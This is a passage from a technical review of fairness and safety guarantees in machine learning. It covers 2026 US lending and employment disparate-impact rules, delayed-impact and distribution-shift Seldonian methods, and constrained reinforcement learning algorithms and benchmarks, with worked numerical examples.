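The lending rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two groups of plaintiffs have challenged it. The first group sued in Washington in May and includes two companies that analyse lending models for bias. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* notes that this group did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second suit in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending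 Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). The rule was still in force in early November.

If a court restores the old rule, a bank that stopped testing for disparate impact might not be liable for the period when the new rule was in force. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that the lending statute protects creditors who followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. The bank would still need to meet the restored definition for future loans.

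Employment law has changed less than its enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because they allowed liability based on unequal effects alone. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* points out. The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

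On October 16, the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law, probably including the 80% rule. The EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* stresses that Title VII itself would not change, so private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact.

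Some states are moving in the opposite direction. According to the same article, Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. In practice, an employer in either state would have to measure a tool's effect on each group to know whether it complied.

New Jersey's rule also affects lenders. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the Association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. Until the courts decide, a credit model that a bank uses nationwide could comply with the federal lending regulation but not with New Jersey's rule.

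### Delayed impact

Every definition so far can be calculated from the model's decisions and, for some definitions, the outcomes it tried to predict. But a decision may also affect people in ways that appear only years later. Suppose the bank closes its selection gap by approving 100 more women. Forty repay and their savings rates rise by 2 percentage points, while sixty default and theirs fall by 4 points. The selection rates are now equal, but the average savings rate of these women has fallen by 1.6 points.

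Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier can meet common fairness definitions and still harm the group that the definition was meant to protect. Their analysis assumed that the user already knew how decisions affect people later, which a bank rarely does. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, introduced an algorithm called ELF that estimates the effect from records of past decisions. Its definition of unsafe behaviour is

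g(θ) = τ − E[I | C],

where I is a later outcome for which higher values are better, such as an applicant's savings rate after two years. To protect women, the bank could set C to "the applicant is a woman" and τ to the women's average savings rate under the old model. A new model is then unsafe if it would leave women with lower savings on average.

ELF uses the same safety test as other Seldonian algorithms, with either Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test. The records cover only what happened after the old model's decisions, so ELF uses importance sampling, as in the insulin experiment. This gives more weight to a recorded decision if the new model is more likely to make it.

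This method requires the old model to have had some chance of making every decision the new model might make. If the bank always refused applicants below a cutoff, it has no record of how loans affect them. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers give every label a nonzero probability, but this helps only if the bank used those probabilities to make its decisions at random. Small probabilities can also increase the number of records needed. If the old model approved some applicants 5% of the time and the new one always would, each of those approvals counts 20 times. The weighted outcomes could then cover a range 20 times as wide, and Hoeffding's bound would need up to 400 times as many records.

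ELF also assumes that a decision has the same effect on a person whichever model makes it. This could fail if, for example, a bank approved so many mortgages in one town that house prices rose. Savings data take two years to collect, so the newest usable records describe decisions made two years earlier. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that conditions may have changed too much since those decisions for the guarantee to hold.

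### The foster care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. The classifier used five features to predict whether each person would have a full-time job after leaving the programme. They aimed to make the delayed impact for both Black and White youth at least as good as under the old model, with δ = 0.1 for each group.

In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that broke either limit. It returned no model when given fewer than 1,000 records, and it returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, though the difference shrank as the data grew. Among the other methods, logistic regression, Fairlearn, the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, and earlier quasi-Seldonian algorithms always broke the limit for Black youth, and some of them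 always broke both limits.

However, the delayed impact in this experiment was artificial. The researchers generated it with the formula

impact = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise,

where the prediction is 1 for "will have a job" and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a different average for each race. They set α to 0.9 in the main experiment. Since the noise does not depend on the model, a group's average impact can rise only if the model predicts "will have a job" more often. Apart from sampling error, the limit therefore required only that each group receive at least as many positive predictions as before.

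A user could have typed that requirement into the existing Seldonian interface without any data on later outcomes. The researchers gave the other methods different fairness definitions to enforce, so those methods' failures are weak evidence of whether they could have met this one. The formula also made every positive prediction beneficial, so the experiment did not include the case that makes delayed impact important, where approving a loan hurts the borrower.

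The experiment tested whether ELF could estimate the effect of a new model from an old model's records. As α fell, noise made up more of the outcome and the task became harder. ELF then returned models less often, and their accuracy dropped from 90% to as low as 84%, but none broke the limits.

### What it takes to change a definition

When a bank changes its definition of unsafe behaviour, the cost depends mostly on whether its records already contain the necessary information.

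| Change | Information the bank needs |
|---|---|
| A stricter limit on the selection gap | Nothing new |
| From the selection gap to the 80% rule | Nothing new |
| From the selection gap to equal opportunity | Whether applicants would have repaid, including those it refused |
| From comparing women and men to comparing racial groups | Each applicant's race |
| From the selection gap to savings after two years | Later savings, and the old model's probability for each decision |

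If a change to the definition requires no new data, the bank can run the new safety test on its current model. Suppose the model approves 57% of women and 60% of men. The bank can use these two rates to check either a 5-point limit on the gap, which is 3 points, or the 80% rule, since the ratio of the rates is 0.95.

The bank can reuse the held-out records if it has not changed the model and did not use those records to choose the new definition. The chance of at least one false pass may then be as high as 2δ. If the model fails the new test, the bank has to retrain it and then either test the new model on fresh records or divide δ between the attempts.

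Retraining is more common with the fairness algorithms described earlier, because they enforce the definition during training. A user of the covariance method has to search for a new threshold, and a user of Agarwal's method has to solve the whole series of weighted training problems again. If the new definition is outside the family the algorithm accepts, the user needs a different algorithm.

Missing information is usually harder to fix. A bank that never recorded its applicants' race cannot test for racial gaps until it collects or estimates this data. In employment, the EEOC has also proposed dropping the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements. According to National Law Review's article on the October rule, this and a related proposal could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on job applicants. An employer could then stop collecting the data with few immediate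 consequences, but if a court or a later administration restored the old standard, the employer would have no records from that period to test.

Adding a long-term outcome to a definition of unsafe behaviour can delay safety testing by years. If a bank decides to protect applicants' savings over two years but has never tracked them, it cannot run its first safety test until two years after it starts recording decisions.

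## Guarantees that assume the deployed population matches the training data

Every g in the earlier sections combines averages over a population, so choosing the population is part of defining unsafe behaviour. The result of the safety test applies only to the population the held-out records came from.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B, and the bank tolerates 10% overall. If 80% of applicants belong to group A, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, so the model is safe. Then the bank opens branches in a new area and the two groups become equally common. The overall rate rises to 12.5%, although the model treats each applicant as before. The rate exceeds 10% whenever group B makes up more than a third of applicants.

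More training data would not have warned the bank. A larger sample from the original population only gives a more precise estimate of 8%.

### Two kinds of shift

In his dissertation, Giguere considers two versions of this problem. In a demographic shift, the share of each group T changes after release, but the probability of any combination of features X, outcome Y and protected attribute S within each group stays the same. In a general distribution shift, anything can change. One of his examples is an image classifier that receives pictures from a different camera, where no single variable explains the change.

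A fairness guarantee can fail because of a change in the shares of groups that the fairness definition doesn't compare. Suppose a bank limits the gap between men's and women's selection rates to 5 points. In one racial group the model approves 60% of men and 58% of women, and in another it approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the second group makes up 10% of applicants of each sex, the overall gap is 3.8 points. If it grows to 30%, the gap rises to 7.4 points, above the limit. A change only in the share of women among applicants would not change the gap, because each selection rate is calculated within one sex.

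Both remedies below deal with shift that comes from outside the system, while *Conformal Policy Control*, discussed earlier, deals with shift that a system's own actions cause.

### Reweighting the records

If the user knows what the new shares will be, the algorithm can reweight the old records to match them. Each record gets the weight

new share of its group / old share of its group.

In the bank's example, group A's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and group B's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted harm rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is the true rate in the new population. The algorithm then runs the usual safety test on the weighted values.

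When g counts only cases that meet a condition C, the weights must use each group's share of those cases. Suppose C selects creditworthy applicants, who make up 75% of group A and 50% of group B. Group B's share of creditworthy applicants would rise from 14% to 40%, so its weight would be 2.8 instead of 2.5. Giguere's method assumes the user knows the training shares exactly, and he leaves uncertainty about them to future work.

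As with ELF, large weights make the test less precise. With weights of up to 2.5, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 held-out cases grows from 0.039 to 0.097. At a tolerance of 10%, the model could pass only if its weighted harm rate were about 0.3% or less. Restoring the original margin would take 6.25 times as many records.

With only two groups, the bank could do better by typing the new population into the interface described earlier:

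g(θ) = 0.5 × E[H | A] + 0.5 × E[H | B] − 0.10.

With 800 held-out records from group A and 200 from group B, the combined margin is about 0.08. The method works because the new group shares are numbers in the formula, but it is less attractive with many small groups because each needs its own confidence interval.

Users rarely know the future shares exactly, so Giguere also lets them give a range for each group. The algorithm searches for the mix within those ranges that produces the highest upper bound on g, and releases the model only if that bound is at most zero. If group B's share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the worst true harm rate is 9.5%, and a large enough sample could certify the model. If the share could reach 40%, the worst rate is 11% and the algorithm should refuse to release it. The algorithm does not have to divide δ among the possible mixes, because only one mix will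 occur and the highest bound is at least as large as the bound for that mix.

### The experiment with a changing racial mix

Giguere tested this method on the Brazilian student records, using linear classifiers. He enforced the same five fairness definitions, again comparing women and men, but now the racial mix of the students could change.

As in the COMPAS test, he treated the full data set as the population, so he could calculate each model's true g before and after the shift. For each trained model, he then used a search program to look for the racial mix within the permitted ranges that made the model most unfair. This is a severe test, since real populations do not change in whatever way is worst for a particular model.

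On the original population, the ordinary Seldonian algorithms produced unsafe models no more often than the permitted 5%. After the shift, they exceeded that rate under all five definitions, while the reweighting algorithms' models were consistently safe. Each estimate came from only 25 trials, and even 25 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the ordinary guarantee fails after a shift than that the new one holds at 95%.

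The version based on Hoeffding's inequality was safe only because it never returned a model. The permitted changes in each group's share help explain why it returned none. The new share could be anything from 0.7 times the original to 30 percentage points above that lower limit, so a group with a 10% share could end up between 7% and 37%. For a group with a 2% share, the upper limit is 31.4%, which means a weight of 15.7 and requires almost 250 times as many records.

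The t-test version returned models reliably once it had enough data. It usually needed more data than the ordinary algorithms, but a similar amount for demographic parity.

Reweighting also reduced accuracy, and Giguere tried to find out how much of the loss was unavoidable. Using his knowledge of the whole population, he searched for the most accurate linear model that would stay safe under the shift. In most experiments, this model was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the best model that only had to be safe on the original population. The reweighting algorithms produced models that were much less accurate than either.

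He attributes this to the best models being too close to the limit to certify. For predictive equality, the most accurate model that was safe on the original population had a g of about −0.0126, while the most accurate one that was safe under the shift had a g of about −0.0021. For the second model to be certified, the gap between the algorithm's bound and the true value could be only a sixth as large. Since that gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this would take roughly 36 times as many records, even before allowing for the weights.

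*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a 2022 conference paper, presented this approach as a family of algorithms called Shifty. It made a more optimistic claim about accuracy. As Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, summarise it, Shifty keeps its guarantees without a loss in performance if it has enough training data. Their replication used the original code with small adjustments, and kept the same fairness definitions and two data sets, the Brazilian records and Adult, so it can check whether the published experiments are repeatable but not whether the method works on other data.

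A second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), published *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* in the same journal. The ¬ in the title means "not" in logic, which suggests that this replication did not fully succeed. The dissertation's results also give some reason for doubt, since its reweighting algorithms did not reach the best possible accuracy even with the largest samples tested.

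### When behaviour within the groups changes

Reweighting fails if people within a group start to behave differently. Suppose a recession raises both harm rates by half, to 7.5% in group A and 30% in group B. With the original 80/20 mix, the overall rate rises to 12%. The groups' shares have not changed, so the weights are all 1 and the algorithm calculates the same bound as before.

The user can make the assumption more plausible by dividing people more finely, for example by region and type of job as well as race. Employed applicants in one region may behave more consistently over time than a racial group as a whole. But the user then has to predict the share of every small group, and the rarest ones can receive very large weights.

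### A worst case over nearby populations

Giguere's second remedy does not need groups. The user limits how far the whole distribution of records can move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(z) is the probability of a record z in the training population and Q(z) is its probability after release, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) × ln(Q(z)/P(z)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the bank's change from an 80/20 mix to an even one, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.223. The reverse change gives 0.193, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If a kind of applicant absent from the training population starts to apply, the divergence is infinite and the method offers no guarantee.

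Suppose the user sets a limit ε on the divergence. Then the average harm after release, E[H′], satisfies

E[H′] ≤ E[H] + min over c > 0 of (ε + ln E[exp(c(H − E[H]))]) / c.

The bound depends on how the harm, H, varies among the training cases. If H is the same for everyone, changing who applies cannot affect the average. If a few people suffer great harm, a small increase in their number can raise the average a lot.

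Calculating this directly would require the distribution of complete records, such as every possible image. Giguere avoids that by assuming that H takes only a limited number of values. A self-driving car's sensors produce complicated data, but the harm might be a yes or no, such as whether the car is near the edge of the road. The algorithm then needs only the distribution of those two answers.

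The true harm rate in training is still unknown, so the algorithm first calculates an ordinary high-confidence upper bound on it from the held-out data. It then considers every training distribution consistent with that bound and finds the worst average harm that could result in deployment within the KL limit.

For a yes-or-no harm with a training rate of p, the worst rate after release is the largest q for which

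q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

The next table applies this to the bank's model, whose harm rate in training was 8%. It assumes that the bank knows this rate exactly.

| KL limit ε | Worst harm rate after release |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 12.1% |
| 0.05 | 17.8% |
| 0.182 | 28.5% |
| 0.223 | 31.1% |

A divergence limit of 0.223 is just large enough to include the change to an even mix, which produces a harm rate of 12.5%. The method has to allow for 31.1%, because other populations at the same distance contain many more of the people whom the model harms. To certify this model at a 10% tolerance, the bank would have to assume a divergence of no more than about 0.0025.

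### The experiment with general shift

Giguere tested this method on the same student records, but ignored race, and covered demographic parity, the 80% rule and equal opportunity. He required that no event become more than 1.2 times as likely after release. He proved that any population meeting this requirement has a KL divergence of at most ln(1.2), or about 0.182, and gave the algorithm that limit. For each model, a search program then chose the most harmful population in which no student's probability had risen by more than a factor of 1.2.

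As in the first experiment, ordinary Seldonian models were safe on the original population but often unsafe after the shift, while the new algorithms' models remained consistently safe. The new algorithms again needed more data and were less accurate. This time, though, the best possible accuracy was almost the same with and without the shift in all but one experiment, so the safety requirement explains little of the lost accuracy.

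Giguere suspects that the samples were too small and expects accuracy to improve with more data. The conversion to a KL limit is another possible explanation. If no event can become more than 1.2 times as likely, a harm rate of 8% can rise to at most 9.6%, whereas a KL limit of 0.182 allows it to reach 28.5%. The algorithm therefore guarded against much larger changes than the search program could make, which also made the safety test easier to pass.

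The difference is greater still for fairness definitions. Suppose a model gives a favourable prediction to exactly half the women and half the men. A KL limit of 0.182 within each group allows that rate to move to between about 21% and 79%. The interface bounds the two rates separately, so the upper bound on the gap between them is 58 points. If the software calculated its bounds as the dissertation describes, no amount of data would let this model meet the 10-point limit used in the experiment. A model could pass only by giving favourable predictions to fewer than about 0.7% of each sex, or to more than about 99.3%.

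A user who can justify the factor of 1.2 should therefore apply it directly where possible. For a simple harm rate, the user multiplies the ordinary upper bound by 1.2 before comparing it with the tolerance. A bank with a tolerance of 10% would then need an ordinary upper bound of at most 8.3%.

### Choosing the limit

Giguere concedes that a KL limit may mean little to non-expert users, so he offers the factor as an alternative. He imagines a lender that wants its model to remain safe as long as applicants are no more than twice as likely to default as those in the training data. But his theorem makes the stronger assumption that no event becomes more than twice as likely, including an application from a 23-year-old baker in a particular town. Default rates could stay the same while some such group tripled in size, which would violate the assumption.

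The bank could base a limit on past data by calculating the divergence between last year's applicants and this year's. But it would have to compare applicants on every feature at once, and with dozens of features almost no two records match. Sorting applicants into a few broad categories makes the calculation possible, but merging categories can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, so the bank could easily choose a limit that is too small. Even a limit that covered every past change might not cover the next recession.

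For a yes-or-no harm, the bound only requires the divergence limit to hold for the harm itself, but this does not make the limit easier to choose. For the bank's model, a limit of 0.0025 amounts to assuming that the harm rate will not rise from 8% to more than 10%, and a bank that could justify that assumption would not need the method.

Other measures also suit some changes better than KL divergence does. If every applicant's income rose by the same amount, the distribution would keep its shape, but its KL divergence from the old one could be large. Giguere suggests developing bounds based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and notes that converting this distance into a KL limit would make the bounds much looser.

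Limits on group shares are easier to justify and monitor. A bank that records group membership can count applicants as they arrive and stop relying on the guarantee when group B passes its permitted share. It cannot detect a change in behaviour within the groups until it observes outcomes. Once it has enough outcomes from the new population, it can run an ordinary safety test on them without assuming anything about the shift, but loan outcomes may take years to appear.

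## Reinforcement learning that limits a summed cost

When a robot moves or a pump delivers insulin, the action changes the situation the system faces next, unlike a bank's decision about one applicant, which rarely affects who applies next. Harm can therefore build up over many steps, and researchers usually describe such problems with a constrained Markov decision process.

At each step t the system is in a state s, such as a robot's position and speed, and its policy π picks an action a. The user supplies a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

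J_C(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1 such as 0.99, gives later costs less weight. In the terms used earlier, the definition of unsafe behaviour is g(π) = J_C(π) − d. The user can choose what the cost measures, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to every step a robot spends within half a metre of a person. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making this formulation the standard way to study safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm.

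### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight, ν, during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost J_C.
2. Replace ν with ν + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The number α sets how fast the weight changes.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus ν times cost.

Suppose d is 25, α is 0.01, ν starts at zero, and the first three policies have costs of 45, 35 and 20. Then ν rises to 0.2, rises again to 0.3, and falls to 0.25. The user does not have to guess the weight, but the first two policies break the limit while the algorithm is still adjusting ν.

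The method therefore guarantees a safe policy only once training has converged. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the choice of starting weight as a trade-off, since a small weight permits violations and a large one slows learning. Even a policy within the limit can break it later. In one simulation in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a four-legged robot stayed close to the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds, and its cost then rose faster than the weight could.

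### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the limit, not only the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, calculates a new weight from scratch at each update. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost, along with how a small change in each parameter would affect reward and cost.
2. Find the update with the largest predicted gain in reward, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must be at most d, and the new policy must stay close to the old one, with an average KL divergence of at most η.
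3. If no update meets both conditions, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as fast as possible.
4. Shrink the step until the estimates from the sampled data satisfy the conditions.

If the current cost is 22 and d is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 3. If the current cost is 30 and the largest permitted update would lower it only to 28, the algorithm goes to step 3.

The predictions are reliable only near the old policy, which is why CPO limits the size of each update. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's true cost is at most

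d + √(2η) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new policy's choices change the expected future cost in the state where they change it most. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted sum can never exceed 100. For d = 25, the bound passes 100 once ε is above about 0.054, and then it rules nothing out.

The proof also assumes exact expectations, but the software estimates them from samples. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) says that approximation errors keep CPO from fully meeting its limits in more complicated environments. Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon.

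In tests with simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while with the Lagrangian method the cost often went above or below it. The tests also included fixed penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot had very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Guarantees during and after training

Neither method has a failure probability δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee with such a probability for the policies produced during training. At each update, their algorithm lets the cost rise by only part of the gap between its current value and the limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks with more episodes per update, but errors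 built into the estimation method keep it from falling below a minimum.

The number of episodes required is large. Suppose training takes 1,000 updates, the total failure probability is 5% and each episode's cost lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the expected cost to within 0.01 would take about 226,000 episodes per update, and estimating how that cost depends on the parameters can take far more. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement.

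A strict limit also requires more data than an approximate one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives an algorithm for problems with finite numbers of states S and actions A and episodes of H steps. The algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all, where ζ reflects how much room there is below the limit. With H = 100 and ζ = 10, the strict version needs roughly 100 times as many episodes. The strict guarantee, called "zero violation", applies to the expected cost of the policy the algorithm returns, so individual episodes can still go over the limit.

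A user with records from an older policy can instead run a Seldonian safety test before release. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that works alongside unfamiliar teammates. The algorithm calculates a high-confidence bound on each candidate policy's expected discounted cost and returns the best policy that passes, or No Solution if none does. It divides δ by the number of candidates, so adding candidates makes the test harder to pass.

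This test is difficult for long episodes because importance sampling multiplies together one ratio for every step. If a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps has a weight of about 13,800. Zorzi and colleagues reduce the resulting noise by also modelling the environment and the teammates. They assume that teammates will not react to the new policy. This assumption could fail if, for example, people keep their distance from a faster robot.

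### What the definition assumes

All these methods use the same definition of harm, which makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| Every step has a cost that the program can calculate | A drug's side effect appears weeks later |
| The cost depends only on the present state and action | A robot must switch off an alarm before entering a room, but its state does not record whether it has |
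| Costs add up over time | Two doses are each harmless but dangerous together |
| The expected total is what matters | A robot is harmless in most episodes and destructive in a few |
| The user knows the limit d | Nobody can say how many near-collisions are acceptable |

Sometimes the user needs to limit a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. A limit on the total suits this case because every kilometre draws on the same charge, and that charge sets the limit.

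But a limit on the expected total can obscure rare, severe harm, as the average score did for the insulin policy that caused dangerously low blood sugar every ten days. Suppose one robot has one minor collision in every episode, and another has 100 of them in one episode out of every 100 and none in the others. Both average one collision per episode, so either both meet a limit on the expected total or neither does. Yet a user might regard the first robot as a nuisance and the second as dangerously faulty.

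Discounting gives less weight to later harm. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, as much as a crash at the start. This makes sense for money but not for injuries. An algorithm can also reduce the discounted cost by postponing crashes as well as by preventing them.

Discounting also changes what the limit d means. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step has a discounted total of 25, but its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 250. A user who sets d to 25, intending to allow 25 violations per episode, could therefore allow 250.

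If costs are never negative, a policy that meets a limit of d = 0 has zero probability of any violation, with or without discounting. However, *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that an algorithm built to limit a summed cost still fails to achieve zero violations when the user sets the limit to zero. One difficulty may be the Lagrangian update. When d is zero, J_C − d cannot be negative, so the weight can rise but never fall, and an early run of violations can leave the penalty too high for the rest of training.

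### Limiting the worst cases

One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst 1% of episodes average 1 collision for the first robot above and 100 for the second, so only the first robot would meet a limit of 5.

The user has to choose what share of episodes counts as the worst. If the share is 5% instead of 1%, the second robot's figure drops from 100 to 20, because four fifths of the episodes in the worst 5% have no collisions. The estimate also uses only a small part of the data, such as 100 out of 10,000 episodes when the share is 1%.

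Another option is to limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Mestres and colleagues' theory covers this definition, but when they trained on it directly, learning tended to stall. They suspect that a single yes or no per episode gives the algorithm too little information.

They therefore used a summed cost as a substitute. If a policy spends an expected 0.05 steps per episode in unsafe states, at most 5% of episodes can contain an unsafe step. But a limit of 0.05 also excludes some policies that meet the 5% standard. For example, a policy that spends 100 steps in an unsafe state in 4% of episodes, and none in the rest, has an expected 4 unsafe steps per episode.

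With discounting, the substitute can also accept unsafe policies. Mestres and colleagues calculate how far the true probability can exceed the intended one. Their humanoid robot's episodes lasted 500 steps. With γ = 0.999, a limit intended to keep unsafe episodes to 5% guarantees only that they won't exceed 6.5%. With γ = 0.99 it guarantees nothing, and in the simplest version of the cost, a robot that fell at the last step of every episode would satisfy the limit. Tightening the limit, in this case by a factor of 30, can correct for this but would rule out many safe policies.

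The strictest version requires the summed cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate class of problem. This requirement would rule out the second robot at any limit below 100. It would also rule out every policy in a problem where bad luck can always push the total over the limit, such as flying a drone in unpredictable gusts.

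### Limits on every step

A per-step constraint requires c(s, a) to stay below a threshold at every step, so the robot cannot make up for a serious violation with a long period of good behaviour. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies such constraints when they must hold with probability 1 even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as possible uses.

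But a per-step limit cannot cap a total such as the car's battery use, because each kilometre may use an acceptable amount of energy while the whole trip uses too much. Wang and colleagues add that constraints on each step often reduce performance and make training harder. Avoiding violations during training also requires a way to identify dangerous actions before the algorithm tries them, usually a safe starting policy or a shield, which is a program that blocks unsafe actions.

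Converting a limit on total cost into a limit on each step's cost changes which policies count as safe. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a limit of d on the total into a threshold of d(1 − γ) per step. With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.25. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 on one step and 0 on every other step has a total far below 25 but exceeds the threshold on that one step.

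### Adding memory to the state

If the robot's sensors show whether the alarm is on, an ordinary cost c(s, a) can express the rule "never enter before the alarm is off". If they don't, the state at the door can be the same whether or not the robot has switched the alarm off, so c(s, a) must have the same value in both cases. The user can solve this by adding to the state a yes-or-no variable that records whether the robot has switched off the alarm.

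This works for any rule that needs a limited record of the past, but each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. In Liu and Li's formula, the number of episodes would grow by the same factor. Someone also has to know in advance which events the system should remember.

The same approach can turn a limit on the average into a limit on every episode. The program adds the remaining budget to the state and subtracts each cost as it occurs. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units can then behave more cautiously than one in the same place that has used none. The algorithm PPOSauté does this, although it performed poorly in the benchmark below.

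### Learning the cost from demonstrations or language

All these methods require someone to write c(s, a). Researchers have tried to infer it from demonstrations instead. The algorithm looks for rewards that an expert passed up. If the shortest route to a delivery point goes through a laboratory and the expert always goes around, the algorithm may classify the laboratory as off limits.

However, many different constraints fit the same demonstrations. The rule might forbid the whole laboratory, only the area near a glass cabinet, or entry while people are working. There may also be no rule, and the expert may just prefer the smoother floor in the corridor. These explanations lead to different behaviour when the cabinet moves or the laboratory is empty.

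An algorithm that chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely still needs an extra assumption, such as a preference for fewer rules. Suppose three routes are equally good, and the expert takes the same one ten times. If no route is forbidden and the expert chooses at random, the chance of this is 1 in 59,049. If the other two routes are forbidden, it is 1. Forbidding every other room in the building as well would fit the data equally well.

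The limit d is also hard to infer from demonstrations. Drivers who average 3 near-collisions per trip may be obeying a limit of 3, or a limit of 30 that they had no reason to approach.

A written instruction can settle some of these questions. For example, "Do not enter the laboratory while people are working" distinguishes two of the rules above. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, LEARN, that trained a network to predict whether a sequence of actions matched a sentence and used the prediction to adjust the reward. A cost could use the same prediction, but the network would have to interpret instructions such as "keep away from people", which gives no distance.

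*E2CFD* has a language model write the cost function as code. The user describes the task and the safety requirement, and provides the original reward and cost functions as examples. The system combines the model's proposals with rough cost functions written by people. A program removes code with syntax errors, and a person rejects any function that clearly contradicts the requirement. The system then briefly trains a policy with each remaining cost function and scores the results. It combines the functions according to their scores and asks the language model to improve them.

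Wang and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed those trained with traditional safe algorithms or carefully designed cost functions. However, the language model also writes the function that scores the policies. If it misinterprets the requirement, the same mistake can appear in both places, and a policy could score well while doing what the user wanted to prevent. The manual review checks for obvious contradictions, so it could miss a subtle one.

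The system also adds the generated cost to the reward as a penalty instead of enforcing a limit. The penalty size, which the language model sets, therefore acts as λ in a soft constraint, and the final policy's cost is not guaranteed to stay below d.

### Benchmark results

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods and one unconstrained method in eight simulated environments, each with three difficulty levels. They called a policy safe if its average undiscounted cost per episode was below 25. They trained each method ten times per task and evaluated each final policy over 128 episodes. The table shows the number of environments in which each method was safe.

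| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward (of 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty (PPOCost) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lagrangian (PPOLag) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lagrangian with a more responsive weight (PPOPID) | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Remaining budget in the state (PPOSauté) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty that rises after violations (P3O) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
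| Limited update size (FOCOPS) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
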